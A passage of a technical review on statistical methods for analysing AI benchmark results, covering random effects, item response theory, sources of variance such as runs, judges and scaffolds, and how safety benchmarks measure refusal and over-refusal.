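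Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two AI models answering the same questions. With few questions, the textbook and bootstrap intervals again fell well short of their stated coverage, while the Bayesian interval for paired data did better. When the researchers set the two models' true accuracies to be equal, the textbook and Bayesian intervals for paired data had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval began to do better as the true difference grew. None of these tests includes several AI models, tasks and repeated runs at once, so they don't directly test the full multilevel regression.

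### Leaving out random slopes, or always including them

Psychologists have argued for years about which random effects a regression needs. In a typical experiment, many people read the same sentences under two conditions, and the researcher compares response times between the conditions. The size of the difference may vary from person to person and from sentence to sentence. A separate random slope represents each kind of variation, much like the task-by-model term in a benchmark regression.

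In 2013 Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily recommended including every random slope that the design allows, and simplifying the regression only if the software cannot fit it. They wanted to prevent false positives, which become more common when a regression omits a slope that varies. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, accepted that risk but showed that including every slope can reduce statistical power.

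Each simulated experiment had 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions, giving 2,000 response times. The average response took 2,000 milliseconds, and the true difference between conditions was either zero or 25 milliseconds. In the case least favourable to Barr and colleagues' advice, no slope varied. The following rates come from 10,000 simulations.

| Random effects in the regression | False positives | Power |
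|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| Intercepts and slopes for people | 4.2% | 42.7% |
| Intercepts and slopes for items | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Intercepts and both slopes | 3.3% | 37.7% |
| Intercepts, both slopes and their correlations | 3.0% | 36.4% |

The fullest regression missed many real differences because it attributed some of the noise to slopes that did not exist in the simulated data, which made its standard errors too large. Its power was a fifth lower than that of the simplest regression, and its false-positive rate fell below the 5% target.

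The design also lets us estimate the harm from omitting slopes that do vary. If the slopes for people and for items both have a standard deviation of *s*, the true squared standard error of the difference is

180 + *s*²/50 + *s*²/20

The 180 comes from ordinary noise, which has a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. A regression with only intercepts gives a squared standard error of about 180 + *s*²/1000, because it spreads the slope variation over all 2,000 responses. The false-positive rate would be about 12% with *s* at 40 milliseconds, 29% at 80 and 43% at 120.

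Matuschek and colleagues propose starting with the fullest regression and removing one term at a time until a further removal would make the fit significantly worse. They used a lenient 20% significance threshold to avoid discarding useful terms too easily. The procedure had more power than the fullest regression when the slopes' standard deviation was below about 40 milliseconds, and its false-positive rate was not much higher than the fullest regression's highest.

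For a safety benchmark, omitting a real task-by-model term is a much more serious mistake than losing a fifth of the power by including an unnecessary one. In the earlier example with ten tasks, the regression without this term gave a standard error of 0.025 when the correct one was 0.050. A nominal 5% test would then find a significant difference between two equally safe AI models about a third of the time. A selection procedure is also less reliable with ten tasks than with Matuschek and colleagues' 50 people and 20 items, because a test on so few tasks can easily miss a variance that matters. Evaluators who want to generalise to other tasks should therefore include the term by default. They can usually leave out the correlations between slopes, as the regression in the previous section does.

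### Few tasks, few scaffolds

Including the right term does not guarantee 95% coverage, because the regression has to estimate the variance of that term. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 does not account for the error in this estimate. Suppose an evaluator averages the difference between two AI models over ten tasks and calculates the standard error from the spread of the ten differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average covers the true difference about 92% of the time. With six tasks, coverage falls to about 89%. Multipliers of 2.26 for ten tasks and 2.57 for six would give 95% coverage.

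Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found a similar shortfall in a logistic regression for coding agents. The regression has random effects for the AI model, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries), each model-scaffold pair, and the item. Each simulated leaderboard had 15 AI models, 6 scaffolds and 200 or 500 items, and included 30% or 60% of the possible pairs. Bulut used the regression to predict the ability of the missing pairs.

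The 95% intervals for these predictions covered the truth between 82% and 92% of the time, depending on the size of the variance components. Bulut attributes the low coverage to the small number of scaffolds, which makes the regression understate the uncertainty about each one's effect. Running more of the pairs improved the predictions, but adding items helped little. The variance of the pair effects mattered most: the predicted success rate was wrong by about 5 percentage points on average when their standard deviation was 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and by 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0.

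Bulut then used real results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, as a partial substitute for a known truth. The regression predicted the ability of agents that Bulut had left out of the fit. For 36 agents whose AI model and scaffold appeared in the data only in other pairings, the 95% intervals contained the ability later measured on the full benchmark in 94% of cases. For 24 agents whose exact pair was already in the data, they did so in only 58%.

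Surprisingly, coverage was worse for agents that were in effect already in the data used to fit the regression, possibly because the regression treated submissions with the same labels as the same system. Such submissions may use different versions of a scaffold or allow different numbers of attempts. Bulut's simulations contained no such hidden differences, so they could not have revealed this problem. A safety evaluator could make the same mistake by treating two tests of an AI model as repeated runs when the model's developer had changed the safeguards in between.

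### How many AI models item response theory needs

Exam boards fit item response theory to data from many students answering a limited number of questions. AI benchmarks usually have few models and many items. For example, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a neural-network method to analyse 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested that method on simulated data, along with marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference. They simulated 18,000 conditions using three versions of item response theory (IRT), with item properties and ability distributions taken from six benchmarks. The abilities of real AI models may be skewed or fall into several clusters, whereas standard software for human tests usually assumes that abilities follow a bell curve.

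Classical methods were sometimes impossible to run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable estimates of rankings and item properties when there were few AI models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 AI models were too few to recover the item properties well. They advise evaluators to simulate data from their own fitted regression and check whether a new fit recovers the values used in the simulation.

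*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It used 12 AI models with up to 32 runs per item, and its diagnostics suggested that 12 models were enough for stable estimates of difficulty. The two findings may be compatible, because the many runs reduce one kind of error. If *n* AI models of equal and known ability each answer an item once, and each answers unsafely with probability *p*, the standard error of the item's difficulty in log-odds is at least 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

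| AI models, one run each | Item with a 50% violation rate | Item with a 2% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 2.06 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Running 12 AI models 32 times each would reduce the first standard error in the table from 0.58 to 0.10. But this calculation leaves out the item-by-model interaction. If that interaction had a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the standard error could not fall below 1/√12, or 0.29, however many runs were added. The estimated item difficulties could look stable for those 12 AI models and still be wrong for others.

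The last column shows why safety items are particularly hard to estimate. A standard error of 1.30 leaves the odds of an unsafe answer uncertain by a factor of about 13 in either direction. This is a serious problem for anyone using the individual difficulties to discard uninformative items or build a shorter test. It matters less for the average difference between two AI models, which doesn't require an accurate estimate for any single item.

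### Random effects with the wrong shape

The regression in the previous section treats named AI models as fixed effects, so it makes no assumption about how their abilities are distributed, but it does assume that item effects follow a normal distribution. On a safety benchmark, these effects may be strongly skewed, with many prompts that almost never produce an unsafe answer and a few that often do.

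*Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (McCulloch and Neuhaus, 2011) reviews what happens when the assumed shape of the random effects distribution is wrong, and finds that the effect depends on what is being estimated. Comparisons within a group are hardly affected. In a benchmark, each item is a group, so a comparison between two AI models that answered the same item is a comparison within a group. The intercept of a logistic regression, which corresponds to a single AI model's violation rate on a typical item, is more vulnerable. In one study the paper cites, a skewed distribution biased the intercept by 20% or more.

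Their own simulation used a logistic regression with 200 groups of between 2 and 40 observations. The true random effects were highly skewed and had far more extreme values than a normal distribution. Across 1,000 simulated datasets for each group size, fitting a normal distribution caused virtually no bias in the comparison within groups, less than 5% in a comparison between groups and less than 10% in the intercept. The true intercept was −2.5, a rate of 7.6% in a typical group, and a bias of 10% would change that rate to 6.0% or 9.5%. This error is small for many purposes, but it could move an AI model across a safety threshold.

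Evaluators cannot reliably tell from a plot of the estimated item effects whether the regression assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. McCulloch and Neuhaus show that the estimates tend to take on the assumed shape, so a histogram may look normal only because the regression assumed normality. A safer check is to refit the regression with a different distribution. When they did this with blood-pressure records from 1,378 women, the estimated change in log-odds per yearly visit stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 under four very different shapes, while the intercept ranged from −4.28 to −3.96.

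Most of this evidence concerns random intercepts. McCulloch and Neuhaus describe random slopes as understudied and warn that, in a logistic regression, assuming the wrong distribution for a random slope can bias the estimate of the corresponding average effect. The task-by-model term is a random slope. If one AI model is safe on nine kinds of harm and very unsafe on the tenth, a normal distribution describes its task effects badly, and the research on item intercepts is only weak evidence that the estimated average difference will still be accurate. A linear regression still estimates the average difference accurately in large samples, which is one reason to report a linear analysis beside the logistic one.

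Selective sampling is a different problem from a wrong shape. McCulloch and Neuhaus discuss two related cases. In the first, a group's size depends on its random effect, as when evaluators run borderline prompts more often. The bias then falls mainly on the intercept, and reached about 30% in one simulation they cite. In the second, the average random effect depends on a predictor, which can seriously bias that predictor's coefficient.

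Benchmark authors can create the second problem by choosing prompts that a particular AI model answers unsafely. Suppose AI models A and B each answer unsafely half the time on 20% of all possible prompts and never on the rest, and the 20% for A is unrelated to the 20% for B. Both have a true violation rate of 10%. If an author tries every prompt once on A and keeps only those that produce an unsafe answer, A's expected violation rate on the finished benchmark is 50% and B's is still 10%. A more flexible distribution for the item effects would not correct this, and collecting more prompts the same way would only narrow the interval around a false difference of 40 points.

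## What re-analyses of capability benchmarks found

Researchers have also applied these methods to real results, mostly from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. These re-analyses can measure how much variation comes from items, runs and other sources, and show whether a different method would change the conclusion. But they can't show which method is right, because the true scores are unknown. If one method gives a narrower interval than another, it could be more precise, or it could understate the uncertainty.

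### NIST's comparison of three methods

For its February 2026 report, NIST tested 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the results, compares three ways to calculate a score and its 95% interval. The simple average pools all the results and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The regression-free method first averages the runs on each question, and uses a separate error formula for each of the two target scores. The third is a logistic multilevel regression.

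On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave each AI model similar scores, but their intervals differed. For the fixed-benchmark score, the simple average's interval was much too wide because it included the variation between questions. For the generalised score, the simple average was valid but had the widest interval. The regression-free interval was narrower because repeated runs remove some of the chance variation, and the regression's interval was the narrowest.

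The regression's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, usually including that question difficulties are normally distributed. NIST reports that the regression estimated the generalised score correctly in simulated data, but recommends only well-specified regressions.

The earlier worked example, with 200 items and five runs, shows how some pairs of AI models in NIST's results could differ significantly on the fixed-benchmark score but not on the generalised one. In it, a gap of 3 points would be 2.7 standard errors for the fixed-benchmark score but only 1.3 for the generalised score.

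NIST also used the regression to compare two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the AI models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the penguin task varied more from question to question than results on the logic task, but varied less when an AI model repeated the same question.

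This contrast arises partly because, for one AI model with an accuracy of 83%, the variance between questions and the variance between runs must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14, so if one is larger the other has to be smaller. But the split determines whether repeated runs are worthwhile. Suppose each task had 100 questions, and the variances between questions and between runs were 0.12 and 0.02 on the penguin task, and 0.04 and 0.10 on the logic task. With one run, the generalised score would have a standard error of 3.7 points on both tasks. With ten runs, it would fall to 3.5 points on the penguin task and 2.2 on the logic task.

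The regression also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates, so such labels are a poor guide for evaluators who want a balanced selection of easy and hard questions.

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian multilevel regression and a software package for fitting it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute. One of their examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reading and reasoning benchmarks. For AI model *i*, domain *j* and benchmark *k*, the log-odds of a correct answer are

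μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall level and *a*ᵢ is the AI model's departure from it. *b*ᵢⱼ is its further departure in one domain, coding or reasoning, and *c*ᵢⱼₖ is its departure on one benchmark in that domain. The regression pulls each benchmark's estimate towards the AI model's level in that benchmark's domain.

The prior for μ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on accuracies between 12% and 88%. The priors for the standard deviations of the other terms are much stricter, with 95% of the probability below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

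The real differences were far larger. In a separate analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, with the same strict prior for the spread between domains, the estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. With 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the data easily outweighed the prior, which would not happen in a small evaluation. If the estimated spread stayed at 0.1, the estimate for a domain with 20 questions and an accuracy near 50% would give 5% of the weight to that domain's own results and 95% to the overall level.

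Luettgau and colleagues report two advantages over conventional methods in the analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both need qualification. They say that the plain average overstates overall performance because most of the questions are about reasoning. The plain average is about 78%, whereas the regression's estimate is roughly two-thirds, midway between the scores for the two domains. The gap reflects the same choice between weighting questions equally and weighting tasks equally that gave 14% or 30% for the cybercrime and weapons prompts. An evaluator who wants the two domains to count equally can average their scores without a regression.

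They also say that conventional standard errors are too narrow, but their chart compares bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are naturally about twice as wide. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The regression's intervals are 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%, so the two methods agree almost exactly with this much data.

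Ordinary *t*-tests and the regression also agreed that GPT-4o was the better of the two AI models on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Neither analysis used the fact that both AI models answered the same questions. The regression used only the number of correct answers on each benchmark, so it could not adjust for the difficulty of each question.

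Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing AI models can also mislead. They conclude that two models differ if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and that they perform equally if one interval lies entirely inside the other. When two scores have equal and independent standard errors, the first condition requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the difference, not the usual 1.96, so the rule misses some real differences. Two models can meet the second condition simply because there is too little data to tell them apart. A model with an interval of 30% to 70% would count as equal to one with an interval of 45% to 55%, although their true scores could be 20 points apart. Evaluators can avoid both problems by calculating an interval for the difference, which a Bayesian regression can easily provide.

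### An agent benchmark with few runs per item

The regression is more useful in Luettgau and colleagues' third example, which uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. They tested four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and planned ten runs per item in each setting. This produced 11,650 results, so data were scarce only for individual items.

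On most items, the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary logistic regression with one intercept per item struggles with this pattern, and Luettgau and colleagues compared it with a beta-binomial version. That version first predicts a success probability *p* from the AI model, the item, the difficulty level and the reasoning effort. It then draws the actual probability θ for each combination from

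θ ~ Beta(*p*φ, (1 − *p*)φ)

Bowyer and colleagues used the same distribution for task accuracies, with *d* in place of φ. When φ is small, most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Luettgau and colleagues describe the beta-binomial version as giving each item its own success rate, but their equations include an intercept for each item in both versions. The beta-binomial version adds a deviation, persistent across repeated runs, for each combination of AI model, item and effort. This deviation plays the same role as the item-by-model interaction *w*ᵢⱼ in the regression for safety benchmarks.

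They compared the versions using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted regression would predict new data, and the beta-binomial version did best. Buran and Čadek similarly found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that adding a beta-binomial term to a Rasch regression markedly improved its fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. This is good evidence that an intercept for each item is often not enough.

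The WAIC comparison is weaker evidence that reasoning effort matters. The version without reasoning effort also lacked the beta-binomial term, so either omission could explain why it fit worse than the best version. The estimated coefficients are more direct evidence. Greater effort improved o3-mini's results at every difficulty level and o1's on easy and medium items, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. For o1 on hard items, the interval included zero.

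*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests how such estimates change when data are scarce. It compares a plain confidence interval, a bootstrap that resamples items, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and a Bayesian multilevel regression. On an agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimate of the effect of reasoning effort was four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the regression's.

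A cluster bootstrap is unstable when there are few groups. If an evaluator resampled the coding and reasoning domains from the earlier example, a quarter of the resamples would contain only coding and another quarter only reasoning. The average accuracy in each resample would be 47%, about 66% or 84%.

A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, because a strict prior can keep it near the same wrong value however the data change. The prior for reasoning effort in the 2025 analysis was fairly loose. It would halve an estimate with a standard error of 1 in log-odds, but reduce one with a standard error of 0.2 by only 4%. A simulation with a known effect would show whether the regression's stable estimates are also accurate. The 2026 comparison reports that methods which ignore the grouping give biased scores, but a question-weighted average is biased only if the evaluator wanted to weight the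 groups equally. The comparison comes from the team that builds the HiBayES package, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Run-to-run noise and the choice of questions

Wang examined a much larger collection of results, with millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs of AI models. Wang calls run-to-run variation "prediction noise" and variation from the choice of questions "data noise". In a paired comparison, data noise is the item-by-model interaction.

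With one run per question, the standard error of the paired difference between two AI models' scores was usually close to that of a single score, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for accuracy *p* and *N* questions. Readers can use this rule when a developer publishes only the totals. If two models score 70% and 73% on the same 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so the 3-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 2.9 points. Using the rule is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' question scores, which is in the middle of the range that Miller reported.

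Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to illustrate the gain from pairing and repeated runs for AI models that solve about half the problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

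Shared question difficulty and run-to-run noise contribute about equally to the variance here, so removing only one leaves about half of it. Removing both leaves only the interaction, which is small.

The interaction was also small on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Wang had about 1,000 answers to each problem from each AI model. The standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, so the interaction typically made up less than a fifth of the variance of a paired difference. It was smaller still when Wang compared two versions of one AI model trained from the same starting point. On 500 software problems, the paired difference between the two versions was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and 3.5 after averaging the results of five consecutive training checkpoints.

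The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests whether AI models can reason about short programs, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At a low temperature, an AI model tends to repeat its answer, so a mistake it would otherwise make only occasionally can become a failure on every run. This turns run-to-run noise into item-by-model interaction. Setting the temperature near zero may therefore produce very consistent results without making the comparison more precise.

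Estimating the interaction from a few runs requires correcting for the chance variation left in their average. When Wang drew five answers per question from the MATH500 data and skipped the correction, the estimated data noise had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. A multilevel regression makes this correction automatically.

All of Wang's data come from tests whose answers are marked correct or incorrect, and Wang warns that the findings may not carry over to other evaluations. The analysis also treats questions as independent. If questions come in groups that favour different models, the true data noise is larger than Wang's estimates, as with the task-by-model term in the worked example.

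### Judges, wording and scaffolds

Messing adds four sources of variation to repeated runs and new questions: the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the choice of AI judge and, for agents, the scaffold.

The clearest effect on a published ranking comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line jobs. Messing re-analysed 22,198 runs by 17 AI models with six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals include only run-to-run variation and separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring AI models. When Messing added the variation between items and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction between AI model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone gives a standard error of about 5 points for a comparison of two AI models with one scaffold. A company that will only use that scaffold can leave this term out, but most leaderboard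 readers want to know which AI model is better in general.

On MMLU, items were by far the largest source of variance in the average score, and the interaction between items and AI models accounted for 10.5%. Prompt wording mattered little, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording that did not tell the AI model to answer with a letter. Many answers to that wording were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. This share therefore depends heavily on which wordings the researcher considers acceptable.

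Messing then simulated different ways to allocate a fixed number of answers on MMLU. Asking every question three times with the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used new questions first and new wordings after the questions ran out. When the number of answers was large, this plan also had about half the error of asking each question once with one wording. That improvement must be in the fixed-benchmark score, because new wordings cannot reduce the variation between questions, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the generalised score.

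In the AILuminate safety data, overall differences between the three judges were the largest source of variance in the average safety rating, at 43.8%. Differences between judges that depended on the item added 16.7%, and those that depended on the wording of the prompt added 12.4%. Items accounted for 20.8%, and temperature for almost none.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight runs, would cost 120 times as much as the simplest one but reduce the error by only another 5%. Using fewer items and more judges would reduce the error by 9% at no extra cost. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

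More data can make an interval less reliable if the evaluator keeps the same judge and wording. Messing tested this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one wording, the interval's coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons, because the interval narrowed around that judge's ratings instead of the panel's average. Averaging three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

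### Why the studies disagree about the largest source

Several other studies have measured how much of the variation comes from repeated runs. Their results range from almost none to nearly all of it.

| Study and data | Quantity whose variance the study divides | Largest source | Share due to runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), coding | Results of one AI model | Items | 5–41% |
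| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Results of one AI model | Mostly items | 29–50% |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Results of one AI model | Items or runs | 23–70% |
| Wang, MATH500 | Difference between two AI models | Runs | Over 80% |
| Messing, MMLU | Average over 200 items, with 8 runs each | Items | Under 1% |
| Messing, AILuminate | Average over 141 items and 3 judges | Judges | Under 0.5% |

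The first three rows concern the results of a single AI model, which usually vary more between items than between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At those values, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error of the generalised score by only 3% to 23%.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found lower correlations in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, where they tested agents on GAIA and on FRAMES, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents. They recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation improves too. That rule would reject some real improvements. Suppose an agent always solves half the items and never solves the rest, which gives a correlation of 1. If a new version always solves the first half and solves each of the others half the time, accuracy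 rises from 50% to 75% but the correlation falls to 0.33.

Wang's result concerns the difference between two AI models, which explains the apparent contradiction. The same reversal appears in the earlier worked example, where items and the item-by-model interaction make up two-thirds of the variance of a single result, but runs make up 60% of the variance of a paired difference because the shared difficulty of the items cancels.

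*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeats, which appears to disagree with both findings, but its repeat term represents shifts that affect a whole pass through a benchmark. The paper leaves about 25% of the variance unexplained. Most of this should be chance variation between runs of the same item, because the analysis also removes each system's average result on each item. The 25% is close to the run-to-run share in several of the other studies.

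Messing's percentages are small for runs and large for judges partly because they describe an average. The judges' share is large because there were only three of them, so their variance was divided by three, while the variance between items was divided by 141. Reversing those divisions shows that, for a single verdict, the variance between items was about 22 times the variance between judges.

Even that result applies more to the level of a safety score than to a ranking, because a judge who is strict with every AI model lowers all the scores equally. *Ask Which, Not How Good* criticises Messing's analysis for studying variation between items when a benchmark is supposed to distinguish between systems. A judge can change a ranking by favouring particular AI models, and Messing acknowledges that the regression does not include this effect.

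## What item-level and repeated-run studies of safety benchmarks found

Safety benchmarks reward different behaviours, some of which conflict. For example, an AI model that refuses more often scores better on harmful requests but worse on over-refusal tests, which check whether it answers harmless questions that only sound dangerous. A regression with a single safety effect for each AI model averages these opposing results together.

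### More than one kind of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how far eight safety benchmarks agree with one another. They estimated a separate ability for each AI model on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. For this part of the study, they used the 134 AI models with a valid verdict on every item.

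A single trait explained 47% of the variance between AI models, and three traits explained 77%. The single trait fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a standard index of misfit) of 0.32, when only values below 0.06 count as a close fit.

| Trait | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | AI judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score, classifier |
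| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The evidence against a single trait is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One test for the number of traits indicated two, as did one criterion when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the traits directly to individual items. They regard "at least two" traits as the firm conclusion.

The scoring methods in the last column may also explain part of the pattern. The two benchmarks behind contextual harm are the only ones scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. An AI model that words its refusals unusually could do badly on both without being less safe. Each benchmark has only one scoring method, so these data cannot show whether differences in scores come from the models' behaviour or from the method. Scoring the same answers in several ways could separate the two.

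The conflict between refusal and over-refusal is clearer. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, are between −0.77 and −0.67. The three correlations average −0.18. If a regression includes a random overall safety effect for each AI model, this average determines the estimated variance of that effect for standardised scores. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate is zero, as it was for AI models A, B and C. Those three might have been equally safe, but the AI models here differ greatly, and their differences on one benchmark cancel those on another. When the OR-Bench-Hard scale is reversed, so that a high score means strict refusal on all three benchmarks, the average correlation is +0.78.

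The average correlation across all eight benchmarks is 0.10 when no benchmark's direction is reversed. An overall safety effect would therefore account for about 10% of the variance in these abilities, and the task-by-model interaction for the other 90%. Factor analysis gives a higher figure for a single trait, 47%, because it can reverse a benchmark's direction automatically.

A regression with fixed effects for AI models can still hide differences in how they fail. Suppose a strict AI model refuses every harmful request but also 60% of harmless ones, while a permissive AI model answers 60% of harmful requests and every harmless one. If the harmful-request and harmless-request benchmarks count equally, both models fail on 30% of prompts, so the regression gives them the same overall effect. An evaluator should report the two behaviours separately or state how much weight each one gets.

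The regression also assumes that an AI model's departures from its usual level are independent across tasks. If its departures on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, averaging over both benchmarks reduces the interaction variance by about 5%, not the 50% expected for independent tasks. A regression can estimate such correlations, but with eight benchmarks it must estimate 28 of them as well as eight variances. This is feasible with 134 AI models but not with three, for which it is better to report each benchmark separately.

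### Items that separate AI models unequally

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates safe from unsafe AI models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the two-parameter version of item response theory (IRT), which drops this assumption:

log-odds of a safe answer = *a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)

Ability θᵢ and difficulty *b*ⱼ have the same meaning as in the Rasch model, and *a*ⱼ is the item's discrimination. If two AI models are one unit apart in ability, their odds of a safe answer differ by a factor of 1.6 on an item with discrimination 0.5 and by a factor of 148 on an item with discrimination 5.

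The fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) nevertheless favoured equal discrimination on seven, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to its heavy penalty on hundreds of extra parameters. Both results make sense if the items really differ but the data cannot show by how much for each one. When the researchers fitted two halves of the AI models separately, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Priors that restrain extreme values raised this to 68%.

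A regression with random intercepts for items has no term for discrimination, so it treats differences in discrimination as item-by-model interaction. It also assumes that this interaction is equally large for every pair of AI models. But unequal discrimination has little effect on comparisons between AI models of similar ability and a large effect when their abilities are far apart. The regression therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty when comparing similar AI models and understate it when comparing very different ones, though in the latter case the conclusion is rarely in doubt. Paired differences avoid the problem when an evaluator compares only two AI models. An evaluator who wants to estimate discrimination needs IRT or Bayesian software, since lme4 cannot multiply an unknown ability by an unknown discrimination.

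Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the same two-parameter formula to six benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 AI models. They also found that discrimination varied between items. Its standard deviation was 46% of its mean on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts, and 97% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The biology test had results from only 29 AI models, so some of its spread may be estimation error.

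Spagliardi and colleagues consider IRT's assumptions reasonable for these benchmarks, partly because the fitted abilities rank AI models almost exactly as the raw scores do and partly because the fit reproduces how often AI models answered each item safely. Neither check tests whether a benchmark measures a single trait. A regression with a separate difficulty for each item will match the item averages even if AI models have quite different weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that safety may not be one trait, since an AI model can resist direct requests for harm and still obey instructions hidden in a document. One of their benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, covers 314 categories of risk.

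They also report that IRT can distinguish AI models whose raw scores are nearly perfect. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. AI models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart in ability. Most of this gap comes from the change of scale, because the log-odds of the two raw scores differ by 3.8. The AI models gave 43 unsafe answers and one, a large difference that looks small when expressed as percentages of safe answers. But the order among the safest AI models depends on one or two answers. An AI model with a single unsafe answer could easily have had none or three in another pass, and IRT cannot remove that uncertainty.

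### How often verdicts repeat

Both IRT studies had only one answer per AI model and item, so they can't show how much answers vary between runs. Other measurements can partly supply this, such as how often two runs disagree. If a model answers an item unsafely with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the run variance. The average run variance across items is therefore half the share of items on which two runs disagree.

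In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of small open AI models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word and so should give the same answer every time. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The answers varied because the hardware processed different mixes of prompts together. Changing the mix changes the order of the arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. The verdicts changed much less often than the text because a refusal can be reworded and still count as a refusal.

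The changes in verdict nearly cancelled out, so refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts moved by at most 2 percentage points between repeats. Chance alone would produce about the same result, since four changes in random directions typically shift the rate by 2 points.

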